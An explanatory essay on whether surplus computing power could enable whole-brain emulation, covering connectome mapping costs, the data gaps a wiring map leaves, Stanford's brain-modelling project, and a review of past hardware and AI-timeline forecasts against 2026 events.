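A Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four to seven of them could hold a model of a mouse brain, and on the lower estimate one would be fast enough to run it. Many university laboratories could afford that, but none has the wiring data for a mouse brain. LineShine has enough memory for a human brain, and its rated speed is about a quarter of what is needed. The images of a brain take up far more space than the model made from them, roughly a million times more for a human brain.

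### From a brain to a wiring map

Mapping destroys the brain. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure after death.
2. Cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), or make it swell.
3. Photograph every part through a microscope.
4. Use software to line up the images and trace each neuron from one to the next.
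5. Check the tracing and correct its mistakes, a job called proofreading.

The thin slices are for electron microscopes, which can show individual synapses. At 30 nanometres a slice, one millimetre of tissue yields more than 30,000 slices. If the images record a point every 10 nanometres in each direction, a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 points, or voxels. A mouse brain has a volume of about 450 cubic millimetres, and a human brain more than a million. The storage estimates in the two versions of the report differ by a factor of two, apparently because one is based on two bytes per voxel and the other on one.

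Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can see details that were too small before. Technicians soak the brain in a polymer that swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. According to Asimov Press, they can now enlarge a brain to twenty times its normal size. That factor applies to length, so the volume grows 8,000-fold. A mouse brain would fill about 3.6 litres and a human brain nearly 10,000 litres, so technicians would have to process the human brain in pieces.

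Light microscopy can also use coloured antibodies to mark particular proteins. Expansion microscopy can therefore supply some of the molecular information that electron microscopes miss and that modellers of the worm had to guess.

Tracing goes wrong in two ways. The software may lose a thin fibre and split one neuron into two, or it may jump to a neighbouring fibre and merge two neurons into one. A single bad merge can assign thousands of synapses to the wrong cell. Protein barcodes help to prevent this by making neurons tell-tale colours. Each neuron produces its own random combination of marker proteins, and if two fragments carry the same combination, they probably belong together. In a version for flies called Bitbow, five colours can each appear in three parts of the cell, making 15 markers that are either present or absent:

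2^15 − 1 = 32,767 possible barcodes

A human brain would not need 86 billion different barcodes, because neurons far apart can share one without being confused with each other. A harder problem is that neurons have to make the barcode proteins while they are alive. Scientists can breed flies with the necessary genes or inject the genes into mice, but a human donor would need gene delivery throughout the brain before death.

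Proofreading has become much faster. In 2018, reconstructing a fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. The team that mapped a whole fly brain cut proofreading to 19 minutes per neuron, but still spent 33 person-years on it. At 19 minutes each, 86 billion human neurons would take about 27 billion hours, or a year's work for some 14 million people. Human neurons are also much larger and more branched than a fly's. Proofreading by hand is therefore impossible at this scale, even for a well-funded project.

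### What a map would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated the cost of mapping a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would cost a further $7–21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. A more recent essay from Asimov Press describes a possible way to do it in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, barcodes developed by the non-profit E11 Bio, and PATHFINDER, an AI proofreading program that Google released in 2025.

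The new figure is about $1.40 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. The projection therefore assumes that the cost will fall another seventyfold and that advances made separately will work together. Researchers have imaged whole mouse brains with the fastest expansion microscopes, but too coarsely to trace the wiring. They have traced dense wiring in expanded tissue only in small samples.

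PATHFINDER's speed is another reason for caution. It can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, and a mouse brain contains about 4.5 × 10^11, so proofreading a whole brain would take about 6.7 million hours. If those are computer hours, a large cluster could finish quickly. If a person has to supervise every hour at $20 an hour, proofreading alone would cost $134 million. The chart of falling costs in Zanichelli and colleagues' short summary uses a budget of $1 billion for a mouse connectome, which seems a safer figure than $100 million.

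Existing maps cover only small pieces of brain. The largest densely traced piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and proofreaders have finished only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of a human brain. People have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

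Scaling up to a human brain multiplies everything by the difference in volume. Twenty electron microscopes working for four years, slightly faster than Wellcome's schedule, amount to 80 microscope-years for a mouse:

80 microscope-years × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

To finish in ten years, a project would need 19,000 electron microscopes running without a break. The same multiplication gives these costs:

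| | Mouse | Human, at 2,400 times the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, imaging | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Wellcome, proofreading | $7–21 billion | $17–50 trillion |
| Newer projection, whole map | $100 million | $240 billion |

A project of this size would surely find ways to lower its unit costs. Zanichelli and colleagues use $100 billion as the budget for a human connectome, which is a little over a dollar per neuron and about a hundred times the price of Fugaku. On any of these estimates, the map would cost far more than a supercomputer able to run a simple model of the brain.

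### Where more computing helps

Surplus computing power would speed up some of this work and leave the rest untouched.

| Step | Effect of a hundred times more computing |
|---|---|
| Fixing, slicing, expanding and staining | None |
| Imaging | Small: software can choose which areas need the finest scan |
| Tracing | Large |
| Proofreading | Large, as far as software can replace people |
| Recording activity in a living brain | Small |
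| Fitting a model to recordings | Large, if the recordings exist |

Tracing a human brain would itself take a huge amount of computation. An exascale machine running at full speed would need two weeks for every thousand operations it performed on each of the 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. A tracing program that used a million operations per voxel would need 38 years, so a hundredfold speedup would turn an impractical project into a practical one. Better compression would also help, and recent AI methods have shrunk such images up to 128-fold.

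Faster computers do not speed up the microscopes, chemicals or technicians needed to scan a brain. A project can buy more microscopes, but it can scan each brain only once. If modellers later discover that a protein nobody stained is essential, they cannot measure it in that brain.

### What a map leaves out

Even a perfect wiring diagram would have the gaps that troubled modellers of the worm. It would also record only a single moment, so it could not show how synapses change with experience. Observing those changes would mean measuring the same synapse repeatedly over hours or days, but the microscopes that resolve a whole brain's synapses work on dead tissue.

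This especially limits copies of living people. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, which proposes rating a brain model by how much biological measurement constrains it instead of by its number of neurons. Zhang and colleagues expect models of individual people to combine detailed maps of a few small areas, statistics about cell types and connections elsewhere, and brain scans of the person. That approach is sensible for studying disease, but it would fill most of the brain with typical connections, as the Fudan simulation did, and would lose the memories held in the person's real connections.

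### Working out the missing values

Modellers could try to infer what they cannot measure by fitting the model to recordings of the brain's activity, but as with the smaller animals, many different settings can fit equally well. Suppose two neurons always fire together and both connect to a third, raising its voltage by 10 units in total. The connection strengths could be 5 and 5, or 3 and 7, and modellers could not tell which from recordings of normal activity. An experimenter could find out by activating one neuron alone, but in people, such experiments on single cells are possible only in rare medical circumstances.

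Brain scans leave even more ambiguity about the underlying circuits. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports on models of 6,986 people, each fitted to that person's functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of activity. These individual models matched the recordings an average of 12 percent better than group models did. But each model divides the brain into just 90 regions of about a billion neurons each, and an enormous number of different circuits could produce the same average signal in a region.

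Even a large surplus of computing power would not make it feasible to find the missing values by trying every combination. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses. If just 100 of them can each be either weak or strong, there are about 10^30 combinations, and an exascale computer that tested one per operation would need 40,000 years to try them all. A computer a hundred times faster could cover only six or seven more synapses in the same time.

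Modellers have a much better method, the one used to train the fly's motion-detecting network. They calculate which small change to each parameter would reduce the model's error, then change all the parameters together. They still need something to compare the model's results with. More computing power finds values that fit the available recordings sooner, but those values are no more likely to be the right ones.

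Zanichelli and colleagues put more hope in finding rules that predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Researchers would look for these rules in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure nearly everything, and apply them to brains where they can only map the wiring. This could leave far fewer unknowns. If a human brain had 1,000 types of neuron, for example, modellers would need at most a million values for the strength of connections between types, instead of 10^14 for individual synapses. The map would show how the number and size of synapses differ from one pair of cells to another. Whether rules learned from a fly hold for a human cortex is unknown, and the only way to find out is to test them on other mammals first.

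### Stanford's alternative

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which aims to train a large neural network to predict human brain activity without mapping the brain's wiring. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

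*University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) describes a project that will record brain activity with two kinds of scanner. A powerful fMRI machine shows where activity occurs but not exactly when. A wearable helmet that detects the brain's magnetic fields measures timing to the millisecond but is poor at locating the source. In the first series of experiments, participants will watch and listen to scenes, direct their attention, and describe what they experienced, using one scanner and then the other. Nine more series will cover other mental abilities. The team will test the model on conditions left out of its training and on other groups' data, and will compare it with simpler models.

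Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out a bold hypothesis. A model forced to match both kinds of recording as well as people's behaviour might reveal activity in finer detail than either scanner can, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". This could be true to some extent, because each source of data rules out possibilities that the others allow. It is very unlikely to reach individual synapses, and a simple count shows why. Suppose all 14,000 hours were fMRI, with one reading per second from each of 1.2 million cubic millimetres of brain:

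14,000 × 3,600 × 1,200,000 = 6 × 10^13 readings

The scans of a hundred brains contain fewer readings in total than one brain has synapses. Neighbouring readings also resemble one another, so they contain less information than the same number of independent readings would. Zanichelli and colleagues exclude such scans from the methods they consider detailed enough for emulation.

The project's researchers want to predict how the brain responds to stimuli and interventions, partly to help patients, which is a more modest aim than copying a brain. Even so, The Transmitter reported doubts about the project's usefulness and feasibility at its launch. Nine days later, Chan wrote that the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants.

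The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) names Meta and Neuralink among other groups that have released or begun building such models of human or mouse brains. They hope the models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Neuroscientists disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity also explains it, but for building AI, explanation matters less than what the model can do. A network that predicts a person's brain signals while she describes a film may not be able to describe one itself. If it could, it would have gained that ability through training on data. It would then be ordinary AI trained partly on brain recordings, and the argument from brute-force simulation would not apply to it.

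### Whether a generic brain avoids the scan

Raising a generic young brain in simulation seems to avoid most of these difficulties, since it has no adult memories to copy. Bostrom listed three requirements for doing this: learning rules, an initial architecture and sensory input. In 1997 he guessed that neuroscientists might know enough to do it in about fifteen years.

Bostrom suspected that the brain uses very few learning rules, "maybe as few as two or three", and that researchers were close to identifying them. The method engineers use to train artificial networks did not seem to be one of them, because it needs an error signal for every output neuron, and most experiences don't provide such detailed feedback. Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, needs no feedback, but Bostrom doubted that it could account for all human learning and expected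 at least one more rule involving reward. Neuroscientists still haven't settled which rules the brain uses. They would also need to know how each rule varies with the type of neuron and how chemicals such as dopamine switch it on and off. CerebroSim did not include learning because of such gaps.

Bostrom considered the initial architecture "a more serious problem". He hoped it would be simple because the young cortex is flexible and its regions look much alike, even across species. He acknowledged exceptions such as the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. People who lose it can no longer learn new facts or remember new events, and no other area takes over. He also raised the objection that whales and dolphins have bigger cortices than ours but apparently no abstract language. He answered that a few simple changes, such as an inborn drive to learn abstract relationships, could explain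 the difference. If he is right, the builders of a brute-force simulation could easily leave out those changes without noticing.

Finding the initial architecture would still require mapping real tissue. Samples from each region might be enough, which would take much less imaging than a complete brain. But the samples would have to come from several very young brains, to distinguish what all human infants share from what varies. The large human sample mapped so far came from an adult.

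Bostrom had cameras, microphones and touch sensors in mind for sensory input. These cover sight, hearing and touch, but an infant also feels hunger, pain and comfort, and learns largely from other people. If learning depends on reward, the builders must decide what the simulated infant finds rewarding, and that depends on signals from its body. In a debate that The Transmitter covered, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault argued partly over whether understanding the brain requires a model of the body too.

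Extra computing power could help to fill these gaps, because builders could try different rules and see which simulated infants develop normally. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of uncertain settings. Ten settings with three plausible values each make 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. A machine with a hundred times the power needed to simulate one brain in real time could complete 100 twenty-year upbringings every two decades, so testing every combination would take nearly 12,000 years. Abandoning obvious failures after a few simulated weeks would save most of that time, but it would miss faults that appear later, such as an inability to learn algebra after ten years of normal development.

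## Forecasts and expert judgement, checked against events

Computers became faster at a fairly steady rate for decades, so anyone with an estimate of the brain's computing power could predict when machines would reach it. Several of these forecasts are now old enough to check. Their hardware dates were mostly good, but the forecasters were much too optimistic about how soon anyone would know enough to build a working simulation.

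### From computing power to a date

The calculation has two steps:

doublings needed = log2(required speed ÷ present speed)

years to wait = doublings needed × doubling time

Bostrom's 1997 paper forecast when supercomputers would match the brain's computing power. The fastest supercomputer that December performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and his lower estimate for the brain was 10^14, which is 67 times as many, or about six doublings. Bostrom used doubling times of 12 and 18 months because the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles at regular intervals, had varied over time. Six doublings take six years at the faster rate and nine at the slower one, which gives 2004 or 2007, and he forecast 2004 to 2008. His upper estimate of 10^17 requires 16 doublings, which gives about 2014 or 2022, but he forecast 2015 and 2024.

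Even a large change in the estimate of computing power needed moves the date only modestly. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or five years, and a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or about ten years. Someone who wants a hundred times the brain's computing power before starting would therefore start about a decade later than someone who wants only to match it.

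The doubling time of supercomputer speed matters as much as the estimate of the computing power needed, and it has lengthened. IBM's Roadrunner reached 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s in May 2008 and Fugaku reached about 4 × 10^17 in 2020, a doubling every 18 months. LineShine, in 2026, is less than seven times as fast as Fugaku, so the doubling time since 2020 has been about 26 months. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes more than 14 years.

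### Hardware forecasts

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his own forecasts had changed over thirty years.

| When | Brain's computing power | Expected machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, in about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, in about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer, by 2020 or 2030 |
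| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer, by about 2030 |

The first forecast assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which nobody funded. The second was right about hardware, since the fastest machine of 1997 exceeded 10^12. But by then Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's requirements a hundredfold, first by starting from the retina and then by scaling up by volume instead of neuron count. At 18 months per doubling, that correction alone adds ten years to the forecast.

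His forecasts for cheap machines have also held up. By 2020 a V100 graphics processor cost about $10,000 and was ten times as fast as he had expected for that price. The RTX 4090 gaming card comes close to the speed he estimated for a whole brain. Both results depend on low-precision arithmetic, which graphics processors do best. If that arithmetic counts, his 1998 paper's prediction of cheap human-level hardware in the 2020s looks right by his own measure.

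In the 1970s, by contrast, Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. He thought the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec countered that robots began to drive long distances only in the 1990s, when the computers available to roboticists went from 1 MIPS to 100.

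Bostrom's hardware dates were good too. In October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which passed his lower estimate within the period he had predicted. If supercomputer speed grew steadily between Roadrunner and Fugaku, it passed 10^17 in about 2017, also within his predicted dates. Individual announcements were less reliable than the trend. In 2000 he had reported that IBM expected a machine capable of more than 10^15 operations per second in about 2005, but Roadrunner reached that speed in 2008.

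In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a given sum would buy enough computing power to simulate the brain at each level of detail. They used two trends. The computing power available for the same money seemed to grow tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. The earlier date in each cell comes from the supercomputer trend, and the later one from the trend for ordinary computers.

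| Level of detail | FLOP/s | For $1 million | For $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019–2042 | 2008–2023 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033–2068 | 2022–2049 |
| The same, plus metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 2044–2087 | 2033–2068 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052–2100 | 2041–2081 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111–2201 | 2100–2182 |

The early dates were wrong. No machine came near 10^18 FLOP/s in 2008, and in 2020 a million dollars' worth of V100s provided 10^16 at best, a hundredth of what the supercomputer trend implied for 2019. Events so far fit the late dates well. Working back from 2023, the slower trend for ordinary computers implies that a billion dollars should have bought roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, and Fugaku delivered that for about that price. If this trend continues, a billion-dollar machine will be fast enough for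 electrophysiology around the middle of the century. The recent slowdown in supercomputer progress suggests that even this date may be too early.

### Forecasts of a working simulation

All the dates in the table show when somebody could buy the computer hardware, assuming everything else is ready.

For everything else, Bostrom's 1997 paper offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists might know enough about the brain's learning rules and initial structure by about 2012. His optimism was reasonable at the time, since computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and he expected better electrodes, scanners and drugs. Many of those tools did arrive, but neuroscientists did not gain the knowledge he hoped for on schedule, which is why CerebroSim still lacked learning in 2026.

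Bostrom had also written that he would outline "the case for" superhuman AI within the first third of the century. In a postscript of March 2008, he explained that he had chosen the phrase deliberately and that one could also outline a case against. Overall, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent. That figure covers every kind of AI, so his estimate for brain simulation alone must have been lower.

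Sandberg and Bostrom's forecasts for animals are easier to check. They calculated that affordable hardware for a mouse would come 11 to 19 years before hardware for a human, so a million-dollar computer able to run a spiking mouse brain would arrive between 2008 and 2023. This forecast seems to have come true. Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, estimates in his Asimov Press essay that a mouse brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 graphics processors. But no emulation of a mouse exists, because nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain.

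The 2008 report also described honey bees, with 950,000 neurons, and the sea slug *Aplysia*, with 20,000, as feasible to emulate on the computers of the day, and Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate. Eighteen years later, the best attempt is a fly model that predicts feeding and grooming but cannot learn. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main limits on the field to be computing power and money for large scanning facilities. They were right about scanning, but computing power has not been what held back work on the worm and the fly.

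### The Oxford poll

The level of detail a simulation needs determines which row of the 2008 table applies. To choose that level, Sandberg and Bostrom relied on an informal poll at their Oxford workshop in May 2007, in which most people chose levels 4 to 6. John Fiala, who proposed the list of levels, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4. He expected that level 6 or finer would be needed to capture the full contribution of ion channels and chemical signals inside cells. Other participants put the minimum for an individual brain at level 5.

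The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thank 13 participants by name but do not say how many took part in the poll. The organisers had invited people interested in brain emulation, including an economist, several philosophers and two nanotechnology specialists, so few may have been sceptical neuroscientists. Nobody attached probabilities to the answers. Even if the majority was right, levels 4 to 6 imply a wide range of dates. On the slower trend, a million dollars buys enough computing power for level 4 in 2042 and for level 6 in 2087.

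### Sandberg's simulated futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to combine the hardware, the scanning and the neuroscience in a single forecast. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random from a range, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results are distributed. He generated 100,000 possible futures, and each one went as follows:

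1. Draw the necessary level of detail, centred on electrophysiology because of the Oxford poll, and look up its computing requirement.
2. Draw a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Draw a future course for the price of computing, fitted to past data but levelling off eventually, and find the year when the budget buys enough.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning begins, and allow about 10 years for it, give or take 10.
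5. Allow a more uncertain period, with a standard deviation of 30 years, for learning to turn a scan into a working model.
6. Take the latest of the three finishing dates as the year of the first emulation.

Among the futures in which emulation arrives, it does so before 2040 in 2.4 percent, by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

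That ranking is fragile. Sandberg repeated the exercise with an older set of computing prices, and then with growth that never levels off.

| Assumption about computing prices | Median arrival | Most often last | Futures in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | Hardware (56%) | 20% |
| Older data, levelling off | 2059 | Neuroscience (51%) | 51% |
| Endless exponential growth | 2115 | Hardware | None |

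Assuming endless growth gives the latest date because a single exponential curve follows the slow long-term average and misses the speed-up after 2000. In the main version of the model, the middle 90 percent of futures for computing power per dollar in 2100 span 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, a dollar buys more operations per second than a kilogram of matter could perform under one of the physical limits Sandberg quotes. The model's inputs are too uncertain to show which of the three obstacles is the real one, and Sandberg did not claim that it could. He wrote that the model mostly combined his own guesses, that the neuroscience was the hardest part to estimate, and that he had assumed the problem of interpreting a scan has a solution.

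The model is more useful for what it implies about surplus computing power. Sandberg calculated how many emulations $1 million would run when the first one worked. If hardware arrives last, the number is never more than one, because the project starts as soon as it can afford a single emulation. A large surplus appears only when scanning or neuroscience arrives after the hardware. The surplus is less than a factor of 1,000 in most of those cases, but many billions in some. So if computers have ten to a hundred times the power needed to emulate a brain and no emulation exists, the most likely explanation under this model is that something other than computing power is missing.

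He also said that if hardware were the obstacle, researchers would get small animals working first and then wait for bigger computers, but if neuroscience were the obstacle, the field might seem to stand still for a long time and then advance suddenly. The worm fits the second description better, because far more computing power is available than its emulation needs, yet no complete emulation exists.

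### Dating trained AI from the brain

Estimates of the brain's computing power have also served to forecast AI that does not simulate a brain. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of raising world growth from about 3 to 30 percent a year. She took several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors, for how much computation the training would take. The simplest is a human upbringing. With Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and a billion seconds, or about 32 years:

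10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra then multiplied by a factor for how much less efficient our methods might be than a child's brain. She settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a median of 1,000, which gives 10^27 FLOP, with a long tail of higher values. She had several reasons for a factor that large. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, was trained on 10,000 lifetimes' worth of play. Babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. And in a brief comparison by Christiano, human-made things took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to produce as their natural counterparts.

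She also assumed that running a finished system, as opposed to training it, would take ten times the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s. This tenfold margin is the closest match in a published forecast to the surplus in the brute-force claim, but she meant it for trained networks, to allow for the state of their designs in 2020.

*Draft report on AI timelines* converts a computing requirement into a year by comparing two curves. One is the computation needed, which falls as algorithms improve. The other is the computation a developer can afford, which is the amount a dollar buys multiplied by a budget capped at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Cotra gave the upbringing anchor little weight, partly because it implied that a company could probably have trained transformative AI already for between $30 million and $1 billion. Her other anchors were far higher. Those based on the training needs of large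 neural networks had medians between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, and the one based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history came to 10^41.

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, objected to the factor of 1,000. He considered a future in which researchers discover the brain's learning algorithm and find that it differs fundamentally from today's neural networks. A program using that algorithm should learn from about as much experience as a person does, so the amount of text GPT-3 needed would be irrelevant. He also thought Cotra had counted the inefficiency of computers twice. At the chip efficiency he assumed, 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 200 kilowatts, which is 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts, so the estimate in FLOP/s already includes that inefficiency. Multiplying by another 1,000, on the ground that human inventions are generally worse than nature's, would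 bring the power to 200 megawatts, and he saw no good reason to do so.

Byrnes gave a factor of one to a computer that simulates neurons, and far less than one to a program that uses the brain's algorithm directly. The lower factor is plausible if somebody finds the algorithm. A factor of one is too low for brute force, because the 10^15 baseline is a functional estimate that doesn't include the computation needed to simulate every neuron. Relative to that baseline, Bostrom's 10^17 gives a factor of 100, and Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 gives 1,000. Cotra's factor is also 1,000, but the extra computation here is for simulating neurons, not for gaining more experience.

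Cotra's overall forecast was centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the error to one input. She had expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation about 30 percent more effective each year, but the true figure was closer to 200 percent. Together with growth in hardware and spending, this meant that the effective computation used in the largest training runs grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied. When John Crox put the corrected figures into a later version of the model, the expected date moved to 2030.

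Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist had warned that such an elaborate model might depend largely on one or two guesses, which it did. Bostrom made the opposite mistake in 1997, when he expected knowledge of the brain to arrive sooner than it has. Cotra and Bostrom were both fairly accurate about how much computing power would be available.

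At the corrected growth rate, starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020, effective computation passed Cotra's median estimate for the upbringing anchor, 10^27 FLOP, in about 2024. But world economic growth has not jumped to 30 percent a year. This is some evidence against treating a human childhood as a good guide to how much computation today's methods need, though the anchor may still be right with a larger factor, since 10^27 was only a median.

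### Trained AI and simulated brains in 2026

While brain simulation researchers waited for data, AI companies used their computing power for training. The raw computation behind the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year, according to the Epoch figures in the Astral Codex Ten essay. At that rate, GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP would grow to about 2 × 10^26 in six years. This is an extrapolation, not a measurement of a particular system, but it is good enough to compare with a human upbringing.

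| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3, 2020 | 10^23 |
| A billion seconds at 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith) | 10^24 |
| A billion seconds at 10^17 FLOP/s (Bostrom) | 10^26 |
| Largest training runs, 2026, extrapolated | 2 × 10^26 |
| A billion seconds at 10^18 FLOP/s (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^27 |

If Bostrom's estimate is right, the computation a company now uses to train one AI model could in theory simulate one brain up to the age of 32. In practice the simulation would need far more hardware time, because the largest brain simulations have used only 1 or 2 percent of their machines' rated speed. Even so, AI companies probably have enough computing power to try. They have used it instead to train models, which gave results at every step.

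One measure of those results is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That is about the longest time METR's tasks can measure reliably. The tasks are mostly in software and related fields, so the estimate does not measure general human ability, but no brain simulation can do even a one-minute task of that kind.

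### What specialists expected in 2026

People who work on brain emulation do not expect to emulate a human brain soon. In May 2026 the Allen Institute described human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", but "likely a few decades away". It estimated that a complete emulation of a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly would take three to eight years. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons also expects a human emulation to take decades, but he now finds it plausible that people reading him today will live to see one.

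These two opinions are not independent, because the Allen Institute's article is about the report that Schons led, which one of the institute's researchers, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote. Schons says he based his dates for small animals on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses from technological trends. He once found the idea of emulation absurd and changed his mind while studying it, which adds some weight to his view. But the field's record is a reason for caution, since Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that an attempt on an insect was feasible. An earlier test will come from a US National Institutes of Health programme, which aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033.

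According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, most AI forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so a few decades is a long time by comparison. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, concludes that emulations will almost certainly come after AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Its author thinks emulations could play a role during the arrival of advanced AI only in the narrow case where governments agree to halt AI development long enough for the technology to mature.

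The memo also compares costs. The author, who used an AI model for many of the calculations, estimates that one human emulation would need about 20,000 high-end graphics processors, mainly because its synapses take up so much memory. Schons gives the same number for a simpler model. At $2 an hour per processor, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. It might run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of its thinking would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same processors could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, emulations would become as cheap as people in 8 to 12 years, but trained AI would get cheaper too.

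### Whether AI could speed up the work

Advanced AI might bring forward the date of whole-brain simulation, and it has already begun to. Schons reports that PATHFINDER cuts the human work of proofreading a wiring map about 80-fold. Better systems could design experiments, search for the rules that link a neuron's structure to its behaviour, and write faster simulation software. Forecasts of "a few decades" that extrapolate from the current pace of neuroscience may therefore be too long, as Cotra's forecast was too long because she underrated progress in algorithms.

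The laboratory work would still take time. The LessWrong memo estimates that the first human emulation would come at least six months, and more probably over a year, after very capable AI arrives, even with billions of dollars to spend. Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before experiments can begin, brain tissue needs weeks of chemical treatment, and a careful team would want to succeed with a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it.

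If AI shortens the work that much, researchers would be using human-level AI to build a brain simulation, so they would no longer need the simulation to get human-level AI. The brute-force route could still come first if trained AI became good enough to transform neuroscience but stopped improving before it reached human level. AI progress would have to stall within a fairly narrow range of ability, and stay there until researchers had finished the mapping, modelling and testing.
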